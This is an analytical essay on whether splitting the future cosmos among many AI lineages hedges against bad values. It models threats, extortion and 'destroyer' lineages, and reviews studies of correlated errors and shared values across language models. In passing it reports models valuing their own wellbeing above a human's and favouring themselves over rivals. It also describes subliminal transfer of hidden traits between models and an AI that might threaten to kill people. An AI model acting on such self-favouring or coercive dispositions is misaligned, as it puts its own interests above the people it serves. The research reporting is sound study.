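Under joint aggregation, a small good lineage can make the future near-best much more easily, because it only has to outweigh the bads by a modest margin. But suppose that a million galaxies of suffering exactly offset some larger number of happy galaxies, so that the future is no better than extinction. If the ceiling is low enough for a utopia around a single star to be near-best by itself, adding one would make the whole future near-best, even with the million galaxies of suffering unchanged. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "scale tipping" and find it strange that such a tiny change in the balance could matter so much.

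If a good lineage has one per cent of the cosmos, the future becomes worse than extinction once the bads elsewhere exceed one per cent. With *k* = 10⁻²², a surplus of a hundred good star systems makes the future worth 0.99, and a surplus of a hundred bad ones makes it worse than extinction. So even on this view, the good lineage's size matters a great deal if the bads are close to it in size.

Joint aggregation may also favour human extinction if there is no limit to how bad a future can be. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. A chance of the worst of about one in 10,000 would then cancel a near-certainty of the best. They add that joint aggregation might not favour extinction if aliens would settle our part of the universe once humans were gone, and would be more likely than humans to make it terrible.

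### How harmful lineages affect the hedge

Dividing the cosmos among more lineages makes it more likely that at least one is good, but also that at least one is harmful. Suppose each lineage independently has a 10 per cent chance of being good and a 2 per cent chance of being harmful, and otherwise produces nothing. Suppose also that a tenth of the cosmos is enough to reach either ceiling, and that the two ceilings are equal.

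A single lineage then has an expected value of 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. Under separate aggregation, the value of ten lineages is the chance that at least one is good minus the chance that at least one is harmful, or 0.65 − 0.18 = 0.47. Under joint aggregation, it is about 0.50. So a few harmful lineages don't cancel the hedge's value if the worst outcome is only as bad as the best is good.

Suppose the ceiling on bads is *M* times as high as the ceiling on goods. Under separate aggregation, one lineage has an expected value of 0.10 − 0.02*M* and ten have about 0.65 − 0.18*M*, so ten are better only if *M* is below about 3.4. If *M* is 10, one lineage has an expected value of −0.10 and ten have −1.18. Under linear value, where *M* is the weight on each unit of bad, the expected value is 0.10 − 0.02*M* however many lineages there are.

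If MacAskill's weights of four to ten also applied to the ceilings, dividing the cosmos would be a mistake in this example. But this result depends heavily on the 2 per cent figure, which is only an illustration, and MacAskill expects people to create bads less often than they miss chances to create goods. If one lineage in a thousand were harmful, ten lineages would be better than one for any *M* up to about 60.

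### Threats

A lineage that is indifferent to suffering might create it, or threaten to, to get something from one that cares about it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources for purposes he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

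Threats can be hard to tell apart from trade. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that both involve paying someone to act differently, and that the distinction depends on a vague idea of what that person would have done by default. A good lineage might pay its neighbour to improve the lives of its digital workers. The payment is trade if the neighbour had chosen the workers' design because it was cheapest, and extortion if it made them miserable in order to be paid. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that no legal system could easily draw this line, and doubt that every party would accept one that reliably prevented such threats.

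Threats do the most damage when someone carries them out. If one per cent of an otherwise perfect future's resources go to carrying out threats, and goods and bads weigh equally, the future loses two percentage points of value, one for the missing good and one for the harm. If bads weigh a hundred times as much as goods, the same threats make the future worse than extinction. If value is linear in resources and goods and bads weigh equally, executed threats that use one per cent of the cosmos cancel everything a good minority lineage achieves with a one per cent share.

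Threats can transfer most of a good lineage's resources to others even if nobody carries them out, because good lineages may be less willing to make threats of their own. This is an exception to the strategy-stealing assumption, which suggests that a good majority with 99 per cent of everything should be very safe. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano accepts that an AI could threaten to kill people, who might have no equivalent threat because the AI is less fragile.

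Suppose a good majority has linear values and holds 99 per cent of the cosmos, and a hostile lineage can use the other one per cent to create suffering that weighs a hundred times as much as happiness. The hostile lineage could then extort the majority. If it carried out its threat, the future would be worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. The majority would do better to surrender everything, as long as the hostile lineage then did nothing harmful with it. If suffering and happiness weighed equally, the majority would give up at most one per cent of the cosmos.

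Saturation makes a good lineage more willing to give in to threats, because it loses little by giving up galaxies. With *k* = 0.001 and no ceiling on bads, a lineage with a one per cent share would give up about 58 per cent of its galaxies to prevent suffering in 0.01 per cent of the cosmos. A lineage with linear values that weighed goods and bads equally would give up only one per cent of its galaxies. The saturated lineage would still achieve 0.81 after giving in once, but giving in would also show others that threats work.

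### What makes threats fail

In the basic example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money. Pressing it would cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to do so. If Bob believes her and considers only this encounter, he should pay. But paying may encourage others to threaten him, so it could cost him far more than $1,000.

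Bob is in a better position if he can retaliate. Suppose he has a button of his own that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would now cost Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000, so the damage to Bob for each dollar she loses falls from $20 to $4.40. A good lineage might struggle to use this defense, since retaliation only works against something the other lineage values, and the good lineage might refuse to cause the kind of harm that would deter a cruel one.

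A lineage could also commit never to give in to threats. A threatener that can predict this has no reason to make the threat. But the threatener might commit first to carrying out its threats whatever happens, and then the victim has a reason to give in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even for two agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. AI lineages might be able to do this, so greater transparency between them wouldn't necessarily protect the victim. The paper also mentions an argument that being bad at predicting others may even be an advantage, because a better predictor can see the worse predictor's commitments and has to adapt to them.

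Having more lineages can make extortion easier or harder. Suppose Alice's button would destroy $1,000 belonging to each of ten people instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. If the ten don't help one another, she can threaten them one at a time. If they all punish anyone who threatens one of them, she has less to gain from each victim and just as much to lose. Several small good lineages might therefore be safer from extortion than one large one, but only if they can act together. *Factors of extortion scenarios* leaves open whether splitting up would work at all.

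A small lineage would benefit most from a general rule against extortion. Few of its neighbours may care about the particular thing under threat, but they may still want to discourage threats as such. Most agents have a reason to support such a rule while they don't know whether they will make or receive threats. Once a lineage is confident that nobody can threaten it, that reason disappears, so lineages would agree on the rule more easily before they know how strong each will be. Enforcing it takes resources, though, and each lineage would prefer to leave that to the others.

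Little has been published about threats, partly because teaching people about them can make them more likely, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied the subject closely. They still conclude that if carrying out threats uses up a small but meaningful fraction of resources, a mostly great future is likely only on views where value has a ceiling, goods and bads are aggregated jointly, and bads don't weigh very heavily. If goods and bads are aggregated separately and have equal ceilings, they expect the future to reach both ceilings and be worth nothing overall.

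### A lineage that can destroy everything

In the most extreme case, a single lineage could destroy everything, including the good lineage's region. Forethought adds such "destroyers" to its model of lineages trading for distant galaxies. A destroyer might want destruction for its own sake, or recklessly risk it while trying to extort the others. The term also covers anyone who would start a space race wasteful enough to ruin most of the resources.

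Suppose there are *N* holders of power. Each independently has a probability *p* of having the right values, *q* of being a rival for the distant galaxies, and *d* of being a destroyer. The future is worth nothing if even one destroyer exists. The chance that there are none is (1 − *d*)ᴺ. We then subtract the chance that there are no destroyers but nobody wants the distant galaxies either, which is (1 − *p* − *q* − *d*)ᴺ. In the remaining cases, good hands hold an average fraction *p*/(*p* + *q*) of the galaxies, so the expected value is

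(*p* / (*p* + *q*)) × ((1 − *d*)ᴺ − (1 − *p* − *q* − *d*)ᴺ)

At first, adding holders of power mostly raises the chance that someone has the right values. Once somebody probably does, each new holder adds little except another chance of a destroyer. When all three probabilities are small, the best number is roughly

*N* = ln(1 + (*p* + *q*)/*d*) / (*p* + *q*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If one holder in 10,000 has the right values, another one in 10,000 is a rival and one in 100,000 is a destroyer, the expected value peaks at about 0.41 with around 15,000 holders. It is 0.18 with 100,000 holders and only 0.00002 with a million. Without destroyers, a million holders would achieve 0.50.

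| Destroyers | Best number of holders | Value at that number | Value with a million holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 5,500 | 0.19 | Almost 0 |
| One in 100,000 | 15,000 | 0.41 | 0.00002 |
| One in a million | 27,000 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| One in 100 million | 50,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Making destroyers 10,000 times rarer raises the best number of power holders only about ninefold. Forethought makes what it calls a wild guess that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people would be destroyers, and finds that adding power holders helps until there are about 10,000. Taken together, its models put the best number between 10,000 and a million, but its best guess for the overall number is higher still because the models omit other reasons to spread power. It gives destroyers less weight than the benefits of diversity because it thinks one actor probably couldn't destroy everything.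 The most plausible route it can think of is for a destroyer to settle a distant region and prepare in secret. Other power holders would very likely foresee this, and could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without verifiable commitments.

### Could anyone really do it?

The best-known candidate is vacuum decay. Empty space may be a false vacuum, a state that is stable for now but doesn't have the lowest possible energy. If a bubble of lower-energy space formed anywhere, it would expand at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. *Destroying the universe* gives a chance of around 90 per cent that we live in a false vacuum, but only around 25 per cent that anyone could deliberately trigger its decay. Triggering it with the resources of the solar system alone looks very unlikely.

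In the example with one destroyer in 100,000, if there is a 75 per cent chance that destroyers can do no damage, the best number of holders rises only from about 15,000 to about 23,000, with an expected value of 0.47. But having too many holders does much less harm, since a million would now achieve about 0.37 instead of almost nothing.

The model gives each holder one chance to be a destroyer, but a real civilisation would face the danger for as long as it lasted. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) argues that as independent actors spread through the galaxy, someone will almost inevitably cause a galaxy-ending disaster unless governance is extremely effective and widespread. Besides vacuum decay, the post also covers self-replicating machines and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.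 If each of ten lineages had a one in a billion chance per year of causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one within 100 million years would be 63 per cent. A single lineage with the same annual risk would take a billion years to reach 63 per cent, so having only one lineage delays the problem without solving it.

One commenter on the post doubts that anything could destroy a whole galactic civilisation unless our understanding of physics is deeply wrong. The commenter thinks a civilisation that has built energy collectors all around a star is nearly invulnerable to everything else. Another commenter points out that even vacuum decay spreads no faster than light, so probes moving apart at close to that speed could put some settlements permanently out of its reach. Vacuum decay could then still destroy most of the value, but not all of it.

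Saturation greatly affects what such survivors are worth. Suppose a disaster destroys 99 per cent of a good lineage's one per cent share, leaving it with a ten-thousandth of the cosmos. Under linear value, it keeps a hundredth of its value. With *k* = 0.001, its value falls from 0.91 to 0.09, so it keeps a tenth. If one star is enough for half of the attainable value, it loses almost nothing.

### How many AI lineages are too many?

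Forethought's figures are for people, and there may be far fewer AI lineages, each with a far higher chance of having unusual values. In the next table, each lineage has a 10 per cent chance of being good and a 10 per cent chance of being a rival.

| Chance that a lineage is a destroyer | Best number of lineages | Value at that number | Value with 100 lineages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |
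| 1% | 14 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 7 | 0.28 | 0.003 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.21 | 0.00001 |

A single lineage is worth 0.10 in every row, so some division is better than none even when destroyers are as common as good lineages. In this example, one lineage is best only if each lineage has more than a 40 per cent chance of being a destroyer. The model understates the possible harm because it counts destruction as no worse than an empty universe. A lineage that filled the universe with suffering could do much more damage than one that ended it.

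The calculation is similar if value saturates and any single share is enough. If each lineage has a 10 per cent chance of being good and a one per cent chance of being a destroyer, and trade isn't needed, ten lineages have an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.65 if destroyers are impossible. But if value is linear and nobody trades, dividing the cosmos has no benefit to offset the risk of a destroyer. The expected value is then *p*(1 − *d*)ᴺ⁻¹, which falls with every lineage added.

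Saturation therefore supports the hedge only if good lineages can contain the harm that others do, but it also means they lose less value by diverting resources to containment. Suppose a good lineage with a one per cent share could use half its galaxies for policing, and that this would cut the share of the cosmos put to bad use from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent. With *k* = 0.001 and separate, equal ceilings, the total would rise from 0.41 to 0.74. Under linear value with equal weights, the same policing would cut the total from 0.009 to 0.0049, so the lineage would do better to keep its galaxies and tolerate the harm.

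## How many independent chances do different AI lineages give?

If ten lineages each have a 10% chance of being good, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one is good is about 65%. Independence is doubtful, because AI developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, and sometimes on one another's outputs.

### What a shared mistake costs

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the ten lineages share a single draw, so that either all of them are good or none are. Otherwise they are independent, as before. The chance that at least one is good is then

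0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.651 = 0.38

Ten such lineages are worth about as much as four and a half independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, since even infinitely many would raise the chance only to 0.55.

| Chance that all lineages share one draw | At least one good out of ten | At least one good out of a hundred | Independent lineages that would do as well as the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 1.00 | 10 |
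| 25% | 0.51 | 0.77 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.55 | 4.5 |
| 75% | 0.24 | 0.32 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.19 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

Common ancestry is one source of correlation. Developers start from a base model, which has learned from a large body of text, and then train it to behave in particular ways. If ten lineages come from two base models, and lineages with the same base always turn out alike, there are only two independent draws and the chance is 0.19.

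Lineages can also be correlated without any contact between their developers, because nobody knows how hard it is to give an AI good values. Suppose the task is equally likely to be fairly easy, so that each lineage has a 19 per cent chance of being good, or very hard, so that each has a 1 per cent chance. Each lineage's average chance is still 10 per cent, but the chance that at least one of ten is good is 0.49, compared with 0.65 if the lineages were independent.

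As before, correlation doesn't change the expected value if value is linear in resources and nobody trades.

### Do today's models make the same mistakes?

On multiple-choice tests, models from different companies tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the paper compared 349 models, and pairs that were both wrong agreed 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

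Models that shared a company or an architecture made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer agreed on 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Counting brands may therefore overstate the number of lineages.

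Dividing the cosmos among several AI lineages fails as a hedge only if every lineage is wrong, whether or not they make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, yet at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Each lineage would act on its own share without a vote, so a good one could do well there even if the others outnumbered it.

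The extra models still helped much less than independent ones would have. The best model failed on 9.5 per cent of questions, and all the models failed together on 1.6 per cent. Adding one independent model with 83 per cent accuracy to the best model would have reduced the failures just as much.

Kim and colleagues also ran a hiring simulation that resembles the hedge more closely. Twenty firms ranked the same applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. If the rankings had been random and independent, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none, roughly what five or six firms with random, independent rankings would produce. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, though, so some of the agreement between models may have been correct.

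### Do they have the same values?

Test questions have right answers, and a model could know them without having good values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied preferences directly. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They used these choices to fit a numerical score to each outcome for each model. More capable models tended to have scores more similar to each other's, even across model families. The researchers suspect that overlapping training data is the cause.

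The models weren't obviously converging on good values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's.

These preferences may also be less settled than the scores suggest. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of different kinds of outcome stayed much the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in different regions, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A lineage's use of its galaxies would depend on such rates, so two models with the same broad ranking could still lead to quite different futures.

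The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) found similar agreement among more recent models. It had models from several developers choose between prominent people, companies and countries. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) describes the resulting rankings as nearly identical.

Different models also give similar answers when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, different models' answers to the same request scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. Randomly paired answers, mostly to different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

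That comparison exaggerates the effect, because any two answers to the same request have a lot in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that two answers to the same request typically scored about 0.7 for similarity even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The original study's pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, but neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

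Parikh avoided this problem by asking 105 models for single words and comparing their answers with older surveys of American students. When asked to name a tree, the models gave "oak" 95 per cent of the time, whereas 31 per cent of people gave it as their first answer. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. When models didn't give the most common answer, they usually gave the same second one. These word choices have little to do with morality, but the results make it harder to assume that separate companies produce independent models.

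Later training can still make related models diverge. Parikh compared two DeepSeek models descended from the same base and found that their most common answers differed in 40 of 96 categories.

The best evidence of real differences in values comes from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They wrote more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's computing costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of them, and most models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. Anthropic's models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while Google's tended to favor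 emotional depth and OpenAI's tended to favor efficiency.

Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to provoke disagreement, so these counts don't measure how often models differ in ordinary use. The models disagreed mostly about how to rank values that nearly everyone accepts. If value is fragile, these differences could let one lineage succeed where the others fail. If it isn't, the differences may hardly matter, and all twelve models might count as one independent chance.

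Some differences between lineages wouldn't help the hedge. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models from many families favour themselves over their rivals. When researchers told Llama, Qwen and Mistral models that they were a rival model, all three switched to favouring the rival. They appear disposed to favour whichever model they think they are. Lineages with that disposition could compete with each other for galaxies and still share the same flaw.

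### Can one model pass its traits to another?

Developers often train one model on text written by another, which could make the two models' lineages more alike. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another's traits from text that seems unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the numbers and train a "student" model on them. The student sometimes shows a preference for cats too.

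Nief and colleagues found that the effect is real but fragile. In one case, the share of a student model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from about 9 per cent to 50 per cent. But the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model instead of a small add-on, and it mostly disappeared when the student's background instructions changed between training and testing.

Traits pass less easily between models with different bases. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers didn't pass between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. But with enough data, some traits do pass. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers told a Qwen model that it was GPT and removed every mention of the name from its output. A Gemma model trained on 100,000 examples of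 that output then ranked GPT first when tested on its identity.

A trait can also survive many generations of training. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained a chain of student models, each on the previous one's output and all from the same base model. The trait weakened sharply at the first step, then mostly continued to fade more slowly over nine more generations. The experiment used one harmless trait in one small model, so it is weak evidence about whether moral values would persist. Still, developers who want independent lineages have reason to avoid training them on one another's output, particularly if the lineages share a base model.

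### When agreement is a good sign

Models may agree because they are right. Kim and colleagues could allow for this by counting only agreement on wrong answers, but nobody has an answer key for values. The convergence that Mazeika and colleagues found could therefore come from a shared bias, a shared grasp of what matters, or both.

A method that makes lineages more alike can still be worth using if it makes each of them more likely to be good. Ten independent lineages with a 5 per cent chance each have a 40 per cent chance of including a good one. If they all adopted a method with a 60 per cent chance of working for everyone, that chance would rise to 60 per cent, even though they would succeed or fail together. Similarly, in the hiring simulation, firms that used the latest models from five companies hired better applicants than firms that used randomly chosen models, although the latest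 models' errors were more correlated.

Models' answers today are also weak evidence about what their successors will do with galaxies. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between models' stated preferences and their behaviour, although it didn't test the most advanced models. Long reflection could also lead lineages that now agree to diverge, or ones that now disagree to converge.

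### How rare are good values?

Forethought's estimate that between one in four and one in a million people would pursue the right values comes from multiplying three rough guesses:

- Between 0.1 and 50 per cent of people would be committed enough to devote most of their resources to doing the most good as they saw it.
- Of those, between 10 and 50 per cent would reflect on their values in the right way.
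- Of those, between 1 and 100 per cent would have started from the right moral intuitions.

The chance that ten randomly chosen people would include someone with the right values could be anywhere from 0.001 per cent to 94 per cent, depending on where the true rate lies in the overall range.

Such wide uncertainty itself creates correlation. Suppose every tenfold step within the range is equally likely to contain the true rate. Each person then has, on average, about a 2 per cent chance of having the right values. If those chances were independent, ten people would have an 18 per cent chance of including someone with the right values, and a thousand people would almost certainly include one. Because the same unknown rate applies to everyone, the chances are only about 13 per cent for ten people and 49 per cent for a thousand.

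The estimate doesn't apply well to AI lineages. Forethought warns that even a small group of people who had seized power would probably be much more alike than randomly chosen people. AI lineages may be even more alike. In 14 of Parikh's categories, the models' answers were about as varied as a set of 2.2 equally common answers, compared with 8.9 for people.

The three guesses also concern things that developers could change in an AI. Few people devote most of their resources to doing good, but developers could train a system to do so, and could influence how it reflects. A method that worked could spread to every lineage. An AI might also start with values that hardly any person has. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that most leading models come closest to the same profile of human values, which lies outside the natural human range and exaggerates what society approves of. A lineage that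 starts with such values might be far more or far less likely than a random person to end up with the right ones, so even Forethought's very wide range may not contain the true figure for AI.

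## How should someone unsure about the shape of value weigh the hedge?

Someone unsure whether value is linear in resources or saturates early may not need to decide. If nothing is lost by dividing the cosmos, splitting it among ten equally promising lineages does as well as giving it all to one if value is linear, and much better if value saturates early. Any nonzero probability of early saturation is therefore enough to favour dividing it.

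But under linear value, dividing resources among lineages is as good as giving them all to one only if division loses nothing. Ten lineages may duplicate work, guard their borders or race for territory, and one careful project may be more likely to succeed than any of its hurried rivals. The credence needed to justify the hedge then depends on the size of these losses, and even more on how we compare stakes across moral theories.

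### How much credence is enough?

Suppose again that each lineage has an independent one in ten chance of being good, but that dividing the cosmos among ten of them wastes 20 per cent of its resources, so each ends up with 8 per cent. Under linear value, the expected value falls from 0.10 to 0.08, a loss of 0.02. If 8 per cent is still enough for full value, the expected value rises from 0.10 to 0.651, a gain of 0.551. For someone with a credence *c* in saturation and 1 − *c* in linear value, the hedge pays if

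0.551*c* > 0.02(1 − *c*)

Rearranging gives *c* > 0.02 / 0.571, or about 3.5 per cent.

This calculation sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 under both theories, which assumes that the difference between those outcomes matters equally whichever theory is right. If that difference matters a hundred times as much under linear value, the loss counts as 2 instead of 0.02. The hedge is then worthwhile only if 0.551*c* > 2(1 − *c*), which requires a credence in saturation above 2 / 2.551, or about 78 per cent.

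In a second example, the hedge wastes no resources, but the alternative is better. The alternative is one carefully made lineage with a 30 per cent chance of being good, while the hedge divides the cosmos among ten rivals with a 10 per cent chance each. The hedge loses 0.2 in expected value if value is linear in resources, and gains 0.351 if one good share is enough. It is therefore worth choosing when the probability that one good share is enough exceeds 0.2 / 0.551, or about 36 per cent, on the common scale.

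In general, if the hedge loses *L* under linear value and gains *G* under saturating value, and the stakes under linear value count *w* times as much, the hedge pays when

*c* > *wL* / (*wL* + *G*)

Both examples favour the hedge because they assume early saturation and independent lineages. If the alternative to linear value is only the gently curved function with *k* = 1, the gain in the first example shrinks to about 0.04 and the threshold rises from 3.5 to 34 per cent. In the second example, the ten rivals are then worth 0.17 and the careful lineage 0.30, so the hedge is the worse choice on both theories. If the lineages are correlated, with a 50 per cent chance that the ten rivals share a single draw, the second threshold rises from 36 to 73 per cent.

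The choice in the second example is also starker than it needs to be, since the careful lineage and its rivals might coexist. If the careful lineage gets 90 per cent of the cosmos and each of the ten rivals gets one per cent, the expected value is 0.28 under linear value. If one per cent of the cosmos is enough for full value, the expected value is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9¹⁰, or 0.76. This division beats giving everything to the rivals on both theories, and it beats giving everything to the careful lineage if the credence in saturation is above about 4 per cent.

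| Weight on the stakes under linear value (*w*) | Ten lineages, 20% wasted | Ten rivals instead of the careful lineage | Careful lineage keeps 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 36% | 4% |
| 10 | 27% | 85% | 30% |
| 100 | 78% | 98% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 99.7% | 99.98% | 99.8% |

The small shares in the last column work like an insurance premium, and very early saturation makes the premium smaller. If a millionth of the cosmos is enough for each rival, the threshold is about 4 per cent even when the stakes under linear value count ten thousand times as much. But lineages that small would need some protection from their neighbours for the insurance to work.

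### Why the theories have no common unit

The value scale comes from how a theory ranks gambles, and that ranking fixes only the ratios between values within the theory. Multiplying all of a theory's values by a thousand leaves its ranking of every gamble unchanged, so the ranking can't be used to compare the size of one theory's unit with another's.

In *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) liken this to an old puzzle in economics. Alice prefers coffee to tea and Bob prefers beer to vodka, but their choices alone can't show whose preference is stronger. In a moral version, a policy would halve average wellbeing and quadruple the population. Total utilitarians think it would be wrong to reject the policy, and average utilitarians think it would be wrong to adopt it. It is hard even to know how to start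 working out which mistake would be worse, and some philosophers think such comparisons are never or almost never possible.

One way to get a common unit is to assume that both theories value some outcome equally, but the choice of outcome can determine which theory dominates the decision. If total and average utilitarianism agree about worlds with one inhabitant, much more is at stake on the total view in nearly every real decision, because the real world has billions of inhabitants. Much more is at stake on the average view if they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants instead.

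Linear and saturating value raise the same difficulty. Suppose both theories give the same value to a utopia around one star, and that this utopia is halfway to the ceiling under saturating value. The best feasible future is then worth two such utopias under saturating value and 10²² under linear value. If the theories instead agree about the value of the best feasible future, they disagree about the single utopia, which is worth half as much as that future under saturating value and 1/10²² as much under linear value.

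The difficulty disappears when the uncertainty is about facts rather than morality. For an average utilitarian, value saturates early if nobody lives elsewhere in the universe, and is nearly linear if there are 153 times as many people elsewhere as our civilisation could create. But if those people have an average wellbeing of zero, even perfect use of the whole cosmos would raise the average only 1/154 as much as it would if we were alone. The same theory assigns value in both cases, so it fixes *w* at 1/154. In the second example, an average utilitarian should then choose the ten rivals if the chance that we are alone is above about 0.4 per cent, compared with 36 per cent on the common scale.

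### Three ways to set the scale

Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example of the problem in which three utilitarian views each get a credence of one third. The numbers are only illustrative, and the utopia in the example is the one confined to the solar system.

| | No limits on value | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
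| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The simplest method is to average across each row. The utopia then scores 0.533, so it is about as good as a 53 per cent chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this method because it makes moral weights depend on astronomy. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the universe within reach was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under linear value, the value of the best feasible future grew in proportion. If that future still has to score 1, the score of any benefit of known size, such as one flourishing planet, falls to less than a billionth of what it was. The discovery alone would have forced anyone using this method to stop giving the linear view any real influence over ordinary choices.

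Another method rescales each theory so that its values have the same variance across some fixed probability distribution over outcomes. Suppose half of all futures contain no good lineage, 49 per cent contain one with one per cent of the cosmos, and one per cent are controlled entirely by good lineages. If one per cent of the cosmos is enough for full value, the standard deviation is 0.5 under saturating value. Under linear value it is only about 0.1, because nearly all futures score close to 0. Equalising the two gives the linear view a weight of about 5, which puts the threshold at 15 per cent in the first example and 74 per cent in the second.

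Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour this method because they want theories with equal credence to have "equal say" in a person's decisions. They formalise that idea in two ways, and variance is the only measure of spread they can derive from reasonable assumptions in both.

They also warn against equalising the stakes separately in each decision, as the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed. This can produce cycles in which someone should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. It would also prevent any decision from mattering more on one theory than another. In a choice between one lineage and ten, the threshold would always be 50 per cent, even when the hedge loses 0.02 on one theory and gains 0.551 on the other.

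Moorhouse and MacAskill's third method compares the views two at a time. On both the view without limits and the view with only a ceiling, the badness of suffering is proportional to its amount, so it is natural to assume that the same suffering is equally bad on both. The two views with a ceiling give the same ranking of futures that are better than extinction, so it is natural to assume that each of those futures is equally good on both. Together, these two assumptions put all three views on one scale.

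In the table, the worst feasible future scores −1 on the view without limits and −10,000 on the view with only a ceiling. Multiplying the first column by 10,000 makes these scores agree. The best feasible future is then worth 10,000 on the view without limits and 1 on the others, so *w* is 10,000. The utopia now scores 1 on the view without limits, close to its 0.8 on the other two, so the result seems less strange than the large multiplier suggests. Tarsney gives the general approach some support, arguing that precise comparisons are often possible between moral theories that share enough principles, even if no method works for all theories.

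The choice of method can reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option with an ambitious one. The safe option has a 90 per cent chance of the utopia and a 5 per cent chance each of the best future and extinction. The ambitious option has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia. If the dystopia is the worst feasible future, averaging the rows of the table gives 0.53 for the safe option and about −333 for the ambitious one. Multiplying the first column by 10,000 changes these values to about 167 for the safe option and about 1,667 for the ambitious one. Equalising variance makes the two about equally good, with the safe option slightly ahead.

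### Should views without a ceiling count for more?

Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that the view that value has no limit should have the most influence on choices between options that are all better than extinction, because the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on that view. This holds on the two methods they find most plausible, variance and pairwise comparison. If they are right, the thresholds on the common scale are too low, and someone evenly divided between linear and saturating value should reject the hedge in the second example.

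The pairwise argument has a weakness, however. Two views can agree about every choice between amounts of suffering and still disagree about how much suffering matters, just as Alice and Bob might rank drinks in the same order but care about them to very different degrees. Their agreement makes it natural to use the same unit for both views but doesn't prove that the unit is the same.

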